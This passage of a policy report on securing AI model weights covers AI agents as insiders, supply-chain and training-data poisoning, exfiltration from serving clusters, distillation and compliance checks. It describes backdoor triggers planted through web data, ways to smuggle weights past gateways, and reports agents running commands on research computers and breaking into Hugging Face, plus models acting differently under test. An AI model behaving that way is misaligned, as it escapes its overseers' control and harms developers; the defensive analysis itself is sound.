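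The same checks have to cover contractors. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used access given to an outside contractor to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The SL5 draft assigns sensitivity levels to suppliers' developers as well as to employees. At a rented cluster, the cloud company's technicians would also need sensitivity levels, so a contract would have to include this requirement in its flow-down terms for subcontractors.

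### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent with a company account can read files and run programs like an employee, so both NIST's draft and the SL5 draft treat AI as a possible insider. This is already a practical danger, since OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's own research computers in July 2026. Thiergart and colleagues leave specific measures against AI insiders to later versions, but they expect much overlap with defences against states.

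Some defences against human insiders also work against AI agents. Limits on outbound data and a rule that code must carry a valid signature work whether a person or a model is trying to copy the weights. Vetting doesn't work for agents, because they have no employment history or foreign contacts to check. The nearest substitute is testing an agent's behaviour, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

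Two-person approval also needs adjusting. Two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake or fall for the same trick, so an agent's approval shouldn't count as one of the two. A standard could also require:

- a separate account for each agent, with permissions that expire when its task ends;
- logs that the agent can't alter;
- automatic suspension, because an agent can do a great deal before a person reads an alert.

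These rules should apply beyond research. The agenda for NIST's July workshop lists a talk on agents that manage a data centre's computing, liquid cooling and energy use. Such an agent could cause the kind of cooling failure a saboteur would want.

### Tampered and counterfeit hardware

For hardware, the SL5 draft largely follows SP 800-161, NIST's guide to managing security risks from suppliers. The operator keeps an inventory of its direct suppliers, recording what each provides, which system uses it and how critical it is. It buys from lists of approved manufacturers and passes its security requirements down to subcontractors, and its checks extend to suppliers four or five steps removed. It inspects critical parts before use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. It also checks where components came from and whether any are counterfeit.

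An operator can't X-ray every part of a cluster with 100,000 accelerators. If someone had tampered with 100 of them, a random sample of 300 would include at least one tampered accelerator about 26% of the time. Raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of about 3,000, assuming the inspection always recognised a tampered chip. An attacker who needs only one altered machine would almost certainly escape either sample. Sampling is therefore better at catching a bad batch than a targeted implant. To make targeting harder, the operator can order parts without revealing which site or system will use them.

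Inspection is even less effective against changes to a chip's design or manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added there could bypass every other defence, and they want chipmakers to use anti-tamper methods throughout development. They also suggest buying from several suppliers where possible, though this is rarely realistic for accelerators, and mention the government's Trusted Foundry programme, which is open only to government contractors. Nevo proposes mapping the whole supply chain, including shipping routes and handling, to find where someone could interfere with a delivery.

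Federal rules on foreign equipment are incomplete. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department drafted restrictions on the sale of Chinese equipment for US data centres, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. Without such a rule, an agency that wants to restrict the origin of parts has to write the limits into its contracts. The supplier inventory would be the natural place to check compliance, provided that it covers power and cooling equipment as well as servers.

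### Poisoned software and training data

Software has a longer and less visible supply chain than hardware. Nevo notes that a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines, too many to review by hand, and recommends better tools for auditing code and replacing insecure components. SP 800-53 provides for operators to write their own versions of critical components that nobody can adequately check. The SL5 draft adds that operators should keep the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain them.

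Training data can also carry an attack. An attacker might publish web pages that teach a model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, then insert a flaw into the code it is writing. The model could pass ordinary tests because they would not include the phrase. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) argues that data needs tailored protections. Thiergart and colleagues compare outside data to a hardware component, since an upstream supplier can tamper with either, and warn that one operation might poison both software and data.

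Their draft treats such content as malicious code. Screening in the staging area covers text, images, audio, video and code, with stricter thresholds for training data and infrastructure code. Reviewers may examine everything the tools flag or only a sample large enough to test the tools' accuracy. If the tools flagged 0.1% of 10 billion documents, reviewing all 10 million at a minute each would take about 83 years of full-time work.

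Thiergart and colleagues say that reliably detecting adversarial content is still an open research problem and that their approach depends on breakthroughs that may not come. They therefore require operators to keep samples of the attacks they find and to record which version of a detector screened each dataset. When a better detector appears, the operator can rescan the old data and identify which models trained on anything it flags. An inspector can check those records today, but no developer can currently meet a contract that requires a guaranteed detection rate.

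## Protecting weights in clusters that serve customers

A developer can keep its training and research on a closed network, but it earns money by letting outsiders use its finished models over the internet. The SL5 draft doesn't cover serving models to outsiders. Under SP 800-53's control on network boundaries, an organisation should put publicly accessible components on their own subnetwork. Thiergart and colleagues mark this part "not applicable" because the SL5 Network has no such components. They reason that as a company comes close to automating AI research, its models' value will come more from internal work than from serving customers. Even if they are right about the most advanced models, a federal agency that buys an AI service is a customer of the commercial clusters, so a procurement standard has to cover those clusters.

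| | Training on a closed network | Serving customers | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Can be none | Must accept requests from the internet at all hours | Attackers can probe the service without entering a building |
| Copies of the weights | Checkpoints in one enclave | At least one copy at every site, loaded in memory | A thief can choose the weakest site |
| Hardware | Often under one company's control | Often a cloud company's | The host's staff and software are close to the weights |
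| Other users | The developer's own staff | Possibly the cloud company's other customers | Data can leak between neighbours |
| Software | Changes constantly | Runs the same programs for every request | The operator can approve a short list and block the rest |

The ban on interactive sessions in the last row would slow research, but it has little effect on inference machines that only serve customers, because nobody needs to experiment on them.

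### The bandwidth that customers need

An outbound limit works on a closed network because the answers researchers receive are small compared with the model. A popular commercial service sends out far more. Suppose a service produces 10 million tokens a second and sends each one as a 16-bit number, for a total of 160 Mbit/s. The developer can't set the limit any lower without turning customers away. A thief who used all of that capacity could copy a 2-terabyte model in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

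The developer could split the service across 100 sites. Each site would need only 1.6 Mbit/s, and copying the model from one of them would take about 116 days, but the developer would have 100 copies of the model to guard. To make the theft take a full year, the developer would have to limit each site to about 32,000 tokens a second and run about 315 sites.

Whether splitting the service across sites makes theft less likely depends on how quickly the operator notices a thief. If each of 100 sites has an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in in a given year is about 63%. The thief then has to finish copying the weights before the operator notices.

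| Arrangement | Time to copy the model | Yearly chance of theft if the operator has a 2% chance per day of noticing | Yearly chance of theft if it has a 10% chance per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 28 hours | About 1% | About 0.9% |
| 100 sites | 116 days | About 9% | About 0.0005% |

Splitting the service across many slow sites makes theft about nine times more likely if monitoring is weak, but well over a thousand times less likely if monitoring is good. A split service and an unsplit one are equally safe when the daily chance of detection is about 4%. A standard that lets developers rely on many slow sites should therefore also test how fast they detect a simulated theft.

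The calculation also assumes that a break-in at one site doesn't help with the next. If sites shared administrators and deployment software, a break-in at one would compromise the others, and a thief who took a different piece of the model from each would have all of it in 28 hours. Each site therefore needs its own credentials and management network, and the operator should install updates at a few sites at a time.

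A thief couldn't use the whole connection without cutting off customers. Taking a tenth of the traffic would stretch the theft to almost 12 days at a single large site, or more than three years at one of 100 smaller sites. But demand falls at night, leaving spare capacity a thief could use unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues recommend bandwidth accounting, which here would mean comparing the data that left the machines holding the weights with the tokens the service delivered to customers.

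The operator should put the limit between the weight machines and the public-facing servers, and let those servers turn token numbers into text, because ordinary text takes about twice as much space as 16-bit token numbers, and web formatting and encryption add more. Services that produce images or video gain much less from a limit. A hypothetical service sending 1,000 one-megabyte images a second needs 8 Gbit/s, enough to carry out 2 terabytes in about 33 minutes.

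### The gateway and the machines behind it

Requests reach a commercial service through an AI gateway, which checks who sent each one and passes it to a suitable server. Guo and Tomlinson note that the gateway can also count the tokens each customer uses, limit the rate of requests and filter harmful content. They expect it to share the usual weaknesses of web services, including faulty authentication, poorly tracked interfaces and configuration errors. Because prompts are long and free-form, the usual check of whether a user may call a particular function often isn't enough.

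A standard should assume that attackers will sometimes take over the gateway. The gateway should therefore hold no weights or decryption keys and have no administrative access to the machines that do. It should send those machines only prompts and receive only token numbers back. Guo and Tomlinson note that some operators put a gateway inside the computing zone, for example to serve AI agents, but the same separation can apply there. Many services also let a model search documents or call other programs while it answers. Separate machines should open those connections, because each one opened by a machine holding weights would give attackers another way to get the weights out.

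Guo and Tomlinson describe logging users' queries and the model's responses as a key initial step in detecting suspicious activity. The logs would also help investigators reconstruct a theft. However, they contain customers' private material, so the operator has to delete them on a schedule and restrict who can read them.

The gateway should also check answers before releasing them. An intruder who controlled an inference server could disguise pieces of the weights as answers to an accomplice's account. The gateway can reject anything that isn't a valid token number and cut off answers that exceed the length the customer requested. A careful intruder would get past both checks by encoding the weights as plausible text. To catch this, the operator could rerun a sample of requests on a separate machine and compare the answers. Small numerical differences between chips would cause some mismatches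 even without an intruder, so the operator would look for accounts with unusually frequent mismatches.

Limiting each account's output helps, but a thief can get around the limit by using many accounts. At 100 tokens a second, one account would need more than 300 years to receive the hypothetical model. With 24,000 accounts, a thief would need less than five days, though the accounts would take up about a quarter of the service's output. That number of accounts is realistic. According to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract its model's abilities. The operator therefore needs to look for groups of accounts that behave alike, as well as limit each one.

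### Rented and shared hardware

When a developer runs its model on a cloud company's machines, the developer, the cloud company and the model's customers have to trust one another. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Customers want their data to stay private, the developer wants to protect its weights and algorithms, and the cloud company wants to protect its data centre from malicious code that tenants might run.

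Confidential computing keeps the host from reading the weights and the customers' prompts, and it usually slows inference only slightly. But it also stops the host from inspecting what the tenant is running, which can leave the host exposed. The developer can reduce this problem by giving the host a list of approved software. The host can check the machine's attestation report against that list without seeing any data, and it can also restrict what the tenant's machines can reach.

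Model owners and customers also have conflicting interests in the owner's logs, which are the best evidence of an attack but record everything customers typed. Automated checks could run inside the protected environment, with staff reading a conversation only after a second person approves. Customers would still have to rely on a contract for assurance that the owner follows its policy.

Sharing machines among tenants adds further risks. Guo and Tomlinson note that operators may divide one accelerator among several tenants to keep it busy. A malicious tenant might then break out of its own area or use a side channel, inferring secrets from indirect signs such as timing. The simplest protection is to bar servers that hold protected weights from running anything for another company. This rule would cost a developer with a popular model little, because it could fill whole servers anyway, but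 a small agency that wanted its own private copy would pay for machines that sat idle much of the day.

The host's security also matters. The criminals who breached Fireworks in October 2026 got in through an outside cloud provider. CNN reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group has found that hackers are increasingly targeting AI assets, including model weights and cloud customers' computing quotas.

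Confidential computing doesn't reliably stop a technician who can open a server, and a developer with 100 rented sites can't guard every rack itself. The experts behind *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among their priorities for AI security. Eighth was a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights, which engineers would still have to design and build. Until such a module exists, a standard needs rules for cloud hosts, which a contract would have to pass on to them:

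- The developer holds the decryption keys, and its key server releases them only to machines that pass attestation.
- The host turns off any tool that can copy or move the memory of a running weight machine.
- Two people at the developer approve each new site, and the developer keeps a list of every copy.
- The host promptly reports break-ins anywhere in its network, including parts that the developer doesn't use.
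- When a site closes, the developer withdraws its keys and the host wipes the machines.

Withdrawing a key doesn't remove weights that a machine has already loaded. The developer therefore also needs a way to shut down its machines remotely, and should practise using it.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. In a September 2026 joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's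 knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

The agencies also say the companies avoid detection by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and by sharing premium subscriptions among teams. When a provider blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. The companies also test the answers for signs that the provider has deliberately made them worse.

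Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

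China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation "a common practice", and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the US Commerce Department, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

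The defence has some merit. The US agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, and it isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. American companies do it too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. None of this excuses fraudulent accounts or hidden locations, the part of the US complaint that cluster operators can do most about.

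People also disagree about how much distillation achieves. A US official quoted by NDTV called it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities, and developers who use it still need computing power.

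Weight security can't stop distillation because the copier receives only the outputs that the service sells. Distillation also needs little data. NDTV reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 training examples from them to improve an Alibaba model. Even a billion tokens, at 16 bits each, take up only 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of the hypothetical model. The hypothetical service would produce that many tokens in 100 seconds, so any outbound limit that let it operate would also let the copying through.

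A cluster standard can still require operators to look for distillation and make it more expensive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory's warning signs include accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum usage, and coordinated groups of accounts. A standard could require operators to log the data that reveals these patterns and to verify the identity of heavy users. It should also require cloud companies and resellers that sell access to the model to share such data with the developer, since a campaign spread across several platforms may look harmless on each one.

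Removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers would save outbound bandwidth and keep the reasoning from distillers, but honest customers would lose it too. The agencies say Chinese companies extract this reasoning to train their own models.

A mandatory standard shouldn't include the agencies' most aggressive recommendation, which is that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security adds that providers can switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. If a service with a million business accounts wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, 1,000 honest customers would get worse answers without knowing why. An agency that relied on the service for benefits decisions or intelligence analysis could be one of them. A federal contract should forbid the provider from secretly altering answers or switching models for government accounts, and require it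 to contact the agency if the agency's usage looks suspicious.

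## Checking whether a cluster meets the standard

A provider may promise to limit outgoing data, hold its own decryption keys and tell an agency before it switches models. The agency needs evidence that the provider keeps those promises. Several kinds of evidence are available, and each can miss problems that another would catch.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Which controls the operator believes it has in place | Mistakes and exaggerations |
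| Outside audit | Which controls worked when an independent assessor looked | Later changes, and anything outside the agreed scope |
| Government accreditation | That an official has inspected the site and accepted the risk | Later changes, and faults that only an AI specialist would notice |
| Continuous automated evidence | Current settings, software versions and traffic | False readings from a compromised system, and most of what staff do |
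| Attestation | A chip's identity and the firmware it is running | Physical tampering, and reports borrowed from another machine |
| Penetration test | Ways in that one team found in a limited time | Ways in that the team missed or had no permission to try |
| Exfiltration test | How fast data can leave by the routes the testers tried | Other routes, including drives that staff carry out |

### What each method involves

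In a self-assessment, the operator records which of the required controls it has in place and reports the result to the buyer. This is the cheapest method, and the operator's staff know their systems better than outside assessors do, but they have a reason to score themselves generously. The Defense Department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation of NIST's security rules, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. SecurityWeek reports that MORSE Corp, an aerospace engineering company, paid $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's claim that it had inflated its score.

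An outside auditor reads the operator's policies and technical records, interviews staff and tests some of the controls. At a cluster, the auditor could pick servers at random and compare their firmware with the approved versions, and ask an employee to try copying a checkpoint without a second person's approval. But the audit covers only the agreed scope and the days of the visit. A developer that rents its machines might leave the cloud company out of the scope, so the audit would not cover the technicians who can open the servers.

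In government accreditation, an official inspects a site and decides whether it may operate. Officials can draw on classified intelligence about how other states attack, which private auditors rarely see. However, few officials have inspected an AI cluster, and the software in an approved building can still change every week.

Between visits, an operator can automatically stream firmware versions, changes to access permissions and the volume of data leaving an enclave to an assessor. An intruder who controls the management plane could falsify that stream, so the meter on the outbound link should be a separate device that signs its readings and that the cluster's administrators can't change. Attestation gives stronger evidence about individual chips. An operator can record which accelerator belongs in which server and reject any report that doesn't match, as Chuang and colleagues did, to make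 it harder to pass off a report from another machine.

In a penetration test, the operator pays skilled people to break in. A break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a team may fail only because it ran out of time. AI agents can now repeat such tests cheaply after every software change. McGraw's *AI penetration testing cannot replace independent cybersecurity assurance* rejects the idea that they could replace outside assessors. An agent can look for flaws in the software, but it can't tell whether guards arrive within five minutes or whether the company checked an applicant's references. It also needs close containment, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test at the time.

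The exfiltration tests in SP 800-53 suit AI clusters well. Testers could place a dummy file the size of the real model in the enclave, take administrator rights on one of its machines and send out as much as they can. With an outbound limit of 10 Mbit/s, no more than 4.5 gigabytes should leave in an hour. If more gets out, the limit isn't working or the enclave has another exit. The testers should try the maintenance connections, the management network and the monitoring system as well as the main link.

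The same exercise can measure how quickly the security team notices a theft, which largely determines whether many slow sites are safer than one fast one. Suppose a standard required at least a 10% chance per day of catching a slow leak, and testers ran five unannounced drills of 30 days each. A team that just met the requirement would catch all five about 80% of the time, compared with about 2% for a team with a 2% daily chance. Because a good team could still miss a drill, the standard should allow a repeat.

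### Why nobody can test resistance to a top state

No tester can imitate an operation by an attacker in RAND's strongest class. A commercial team can't legally blackmail an engineer or plant a backdoor in a chip factory, and it doesn't have a state's stock of unknown software flaws. An intelligence agency that has such a stock would be unlikely to reveal it to test a private company.

To be 95% confident that such operations succeed less than 5% of the time, testers would have to make 59 independent attempts and fail every time. At RAND's upper budget of $1 billion per attempt, this would cost $59 billion, and the cluster would have changed long before the testers finished. With a single failed attempt, they could rule out only a success rate above 95% at the same confidence level.

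An assessor can avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that the attacker is already inside. The assessor then asks whether the remaining defences work, and the answers depend much less on how skilled or rich the attacker is:

- Can someone with full administrator rights on an enclave machine exceed the outbound limit or switch off its meter?
- Can one person, acting alone, release the keys to a checkpoint?
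- Does a server with altered firmware still receive decryption keys?
- Does a search of the storage systems find copies of the weights that are missing from the operator's list?
- How long do guards take to reach a rack after the first alarm?

Assessors can't test some assumptions on site, such as the absence of a backdoor in the accelerators. They should list these in the report, and government specialists with access to intelligence could then judge how likely each one is to be false. A certificate should list the controls and the date each one passed its tests. It shouldn't declare that the cluster can resist an attack by a state, because none of those tests would prove it.

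### Who should judge

Thiergart and colleagues leave approval of a facility to the company's own security chief or site manager, whereas a SCIF needs a government official's approval. The company's officer knows the site and can decide quickly, but works for executives who lose money every day the building stands empty. Since the company also designates the covered models, it would choose what to protect, build the protection and approve its own work.

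That arrangement is reasonable for a company preparing itself, but a federal agency needs someone independent to check the cluster. Commercial auditors could do this, and six companies have promised under a White House accord to hire outside auditors. But the developer usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may hesitate to fail a large client. An agency could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor from an approved list, charging the developer a fixed fee and receiving the full report directly.

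AI companies have also begun to admit outsiders for a different purpose. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic's evaluators seem to have broader access, while OpenAI has brought in a wider range of expertise.

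All four organisations specialise in how models behave or how they work internally, rather than in networks, buildings or staff vetting. An agency shouldn't treat their reports as evidence of weight security unless an agreement specifically gives them that task. The arrangement itself would suit security well, because an assessor who works on site for months can watch repairs, staff changes and emergency exceptions that a visiting auditor would never see. But long stays can make assessors too friendly with their hosts, so the agency should rotate them.

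For a cluster that holds a model important to national security, it would probably be best for the company to assess itself and sign the result, an independent team to run the tests, and a government official to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A less sensitive service could do without the official.

### CMMC's long road to outside assessment

The Defense Department has already tried to move its suppliers from self-assessment to outside checks through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Congress has since tied AI security to the programme by statute. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information, known as controlled unclassified information (CUI), have had to follow NIST's rules since 2017. For eight years, according to CSIS, the government mostly relied on their own assurances that they complied.

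The department established CMMC in 2020 to check that contractors complied, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The first version had five levels and relied on outside assessors. Companies complained about its cost and complexity, and the Biden administration began a review in early 2021. The revised version, announced in November 2021, had three levels and allowed many more self-assessments, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Writing the regulations took years, and the programme's rule took effect in December 2024. The rule that put CMMC into defence contracts was published in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), and the first requirements appeared in contracts on 10 November 2025.

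| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information from ordinary contract work | 15 basic measures | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171, Revision 2 | Outside assessment for many contracts from November 2026, and self-assessment for the rest |
| 3 | CUI in high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Level 2, plus further controls from SP 800-172 | Government-led assessment from November 2027 |

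A certificate from an outside assessor would generally have lasted three years. By late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. GAO warned that the department hadn't shown whether they could meet demand, and that granting waivers to cope with a shortage of assessors would defeat the programme's purpose.

### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, four months before the outside assessments were due to begin, the Defense Department suspended them and ordered a 60-day review. It kept the self-assessments, and its programme page says its own officials will still carry out selected assessments. On 3 September a senior procurement official made the suspension binding through a class deviation, an order that changes the rules for a group of contracts. MeriTalk reports that the order requires contracting officers to remove outside assessments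 from current contracts and open solicitations.

The department's main argument was cost. It cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. The department had earlier estimated that an outside assessment of a small company would cost about $102,000, of which roughly $31,000 would go to the assessors. That estimate assumes the company already has the controls its contracts have required since 2017. CSIS points out that some critics confuse the cost of proving security with the larger cost of achieving it.

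By the Small Business Administration's figures, a company that assesses itself would still pay about 65% of what it costs a company that hires an assessor. The assessors' fee would be about 5% of the higher total. The sums are still large for small suppliers. The head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing that it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

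Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment only checks a company's security at one moment. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that Davies wanted checks to be continuous and to keep pace with attackers. She also criticised CMMC for concentrating on data and ignoring the machinery on manufacturing lines.

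Davies was right that a certificate can go out of date quickly. But the suspension left contractors handling CUI with a self-assessment every three years and a signed affirmation every year, which also check security only at one moment and are less independent. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC assessors and so has an obvious interest in the result, defended verification by private assessors and called its approach "the converse of bureaucracy". MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* (2026) reports that specialists disagreed over whether to adjust the outside assessments or move towards measuring security outcomes.

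The review has produced options but no final decision. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the department's task force had outlined short-term and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's account of that reporting, lists clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, credit for work under other security frameworks and a possible narrower restart of outside assessments. It adds that the department's summaries of 997 responses described several separate expenses, including software licences and documentation, rather than one price for CMMC. The outside assessments were still on hold at the hearing on 18 November. Davies has since become acting national cyber director, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reports that it is unclear whether she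 will remain Pentagon CIO.

### Which lessons apply to AI developers

CMMC's trouble with CUI shows why a contract has to identify exactly what it protects. Contractors often can't tell which documents count as CUI, so they secure everything. The owner of a parts manufacturer told the November hearing that nobody can neatly remove the sensitive details from an engineering drawing. Weights are easier to identify because they are large files that a few programs use. A contract that names the covered models, their checkpoints and any compressed copies should avoid most of this confusion if the developer keeps an accurate list of where they are.

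Main contractors have also required Level 2 of small suppliers that don't handle CUI, in case they need to later. A clause on weight security could spread in the same way to every software vendor and caterer. It should flow down only to companies that store weights, administer the machines that hold them or send people into the rooms that house those machines.

The cost argument mostly doesn't apply to leading AI developers, which are far larger than a five-person supplier. For them, $593,800 is about 0.3% of the cost of a $200 million training run. An assessment of a large cluster would cost more than that, but ten times as much would be about 3%. The delay to research is a better measure of the burden than an assessor's fee, which doesn't include it. The expense would be harder on smaller AI companies that sell to the government, so a standard could let them run their models on a cluster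 that another company has already had assessed.

The number of assessors is also less of a problem. If ten developers had five sites each and every site needed eight assessors for three weeks a year, the work would take 1,200 person-weeks a year, or about 26 full-time people. The difficulty would be finding 26 people who understand accelerator firmware, shielded buildings and insider threats, and the government would probably have to train some of them before the requirement began. With so few developers, each assessor would also depend heavily on a few clients.

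CMMC protects the government's own information, whereas a developer's weights belong to the developer, which already has a commercial reason to guard them. The government has a broader interest because a theft could harm people who have no contract with the company. Ordinary commercial security that satisfies the developer may therefore still leave a model exposed to theft by nation-states. Level 3 of CMMC, which uses government-led assessments, comes closest to addressing this problem, but the department suspended it before it began, so there is no experience to draw on.

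One specialist told MeriTalk that contractors had made budget and staffing decisions expecting outside assessments under CMMC. The department withdrew those assessments eight months after the first phase began. An AI developer that built a shielded data hall to meet a rule that might disappear would be taking a much larger risk than those contractors did. A contract with its own testing requirements would be less exposed to changes in a department-wide programme.

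### Punishing false statements

The suspension of outside assessments left in place the main legal threat to contractors that misreport their security. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive can't avoid liability by signing a form without checking it. Employees may sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The law firm argues that the suspension increases contractors' legal risk because the signing executive no longer has an independent record to rely on.

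The largest settlement so far in a cybersecurity case under the False Claims Act came on 3 November 2026. ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which supplied the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, agreed to pay $13 million over claims for payment made between January 2018 and October 2024. Full compliance with SP 800-171 earns 110 points, and a contractor loses points for each requirement it misses. The government alleged that, based on warnings from outside consultants in November 2018 and September 2024, the companies would have scored -59 and 21 (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026). The companies didn't admit liability, and the government didn't allege that anyone had stolen data. The parent company said it had fixed the problems before the settlement (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026).

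The companies' former head of cybersecurity brought the case and will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the total. He said he had raised the problems internally without result. Half the settlement was restitution, so ILC paid double the loss instead of the maximum triple, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026). The lawsuit also accused an accredited CMMC assessment organisation that had worked for ILC, but those claims were voluntarily dismissed. Smaller cases continue. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 in a settlement over the security terms of a defence contract, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).

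ILC's consultants found the gaps years before the government acted, which is a strong reason for a weight-security clause to require that assessors' reports go straight to the agency. The government also alleged that ILC had used a cloud provider without making sure the provider met federal security requirements, so a developer that rents its cluster could face similar liability for failing to check its host. The Act works only if the developer has made a specific statement that someone can prove false, such as "no enclave can send out more than 10 Mbit/s" rather than "we take weight security seriously."

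The Act has limits as a deterrent. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a false statement counts only if it is material, meaning it would matter to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knew that a developer had missed a requirement and kept paying, the government's case would be much weaker. The government also has to show what it lost, which is hard when the AI service worked as promised and the stolen weights belonged to the developer. A contract could address this by pricing security separately, so that a court could see what the agency had paid for and not received.

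Whistleblowers started the cases that led to 11 of the 17 settlements Arnold & Porter counts under the Justice Department's programme for such cases. AI companies would have many potential whistleblowers, but the SL5 draft's strict confidentiality agreements and restrictions on departing staff could make them afraid to speak up. A contract should therefore require the developer to tell its staff, in writing, that no such agreement stops them from reporting a security failure to the government.

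## What federal contract rules already protect

The False Claims Act can punish a developer only for breaking a promise, so its usefulness depends largely on which security promises federal contracts already contain. Most of the rules that apply to an AI company selling to the government start by defining the information they protect, and that definition usually determines whether a rule covers the developer's own copies of its model weights.

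### Rules about the government's information

The most basic rule is FAR 52.204-21, a clause that agencies have used since 2016. It protects "federal contract information", meaning non-public information that the government supplies, or that a contractor generates for it, under a contract for a product or service. Contractors must protect any of their systems that hold this information with 15 measures, such as admitting only authorised users, escorting visitors and scanning for malicious code.

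The weights of a commercial model fall outside that definition because the developer produced them for its own business. If an agency pays a developer to summarise unpublished reports, the 15 measures apply to the servers that store the reports and summaries, and incidentally protect any weights on the same servers. The training cluster and checkpoint storage never hold the reports, so the clause does not cover them. Even on the covered servers, the measures do not require two-person approval for copying files or limits on outgoing traffic.

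Defence contractors also work under DFARS 252.204-7012, which protects "covered defense information". This includes military technical data and other CUI that the Defense Department supplies or the contractor develops to perform the contract. The contractor must follow SP 800-171 on the systems that hold this information, report hacking incidents within 72 hours and pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle it. According to the National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026), the clause stayed in force when the department paused CMMC's outside assessments. The department also plans to move CMMC from Revision 2 of SP 800-171 to Revision 3 but has given no date.

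This clause could cover some model weights. If the Defense Department paid a developer to train a model on sensitive sonar recordings, the weights might well count as military technical data, and the developer would have to guard them. A general-purpose model that the same developer licenses to the department would not qualify, because the CUI regulation, 32 CFR Part 2002, excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was created for one.

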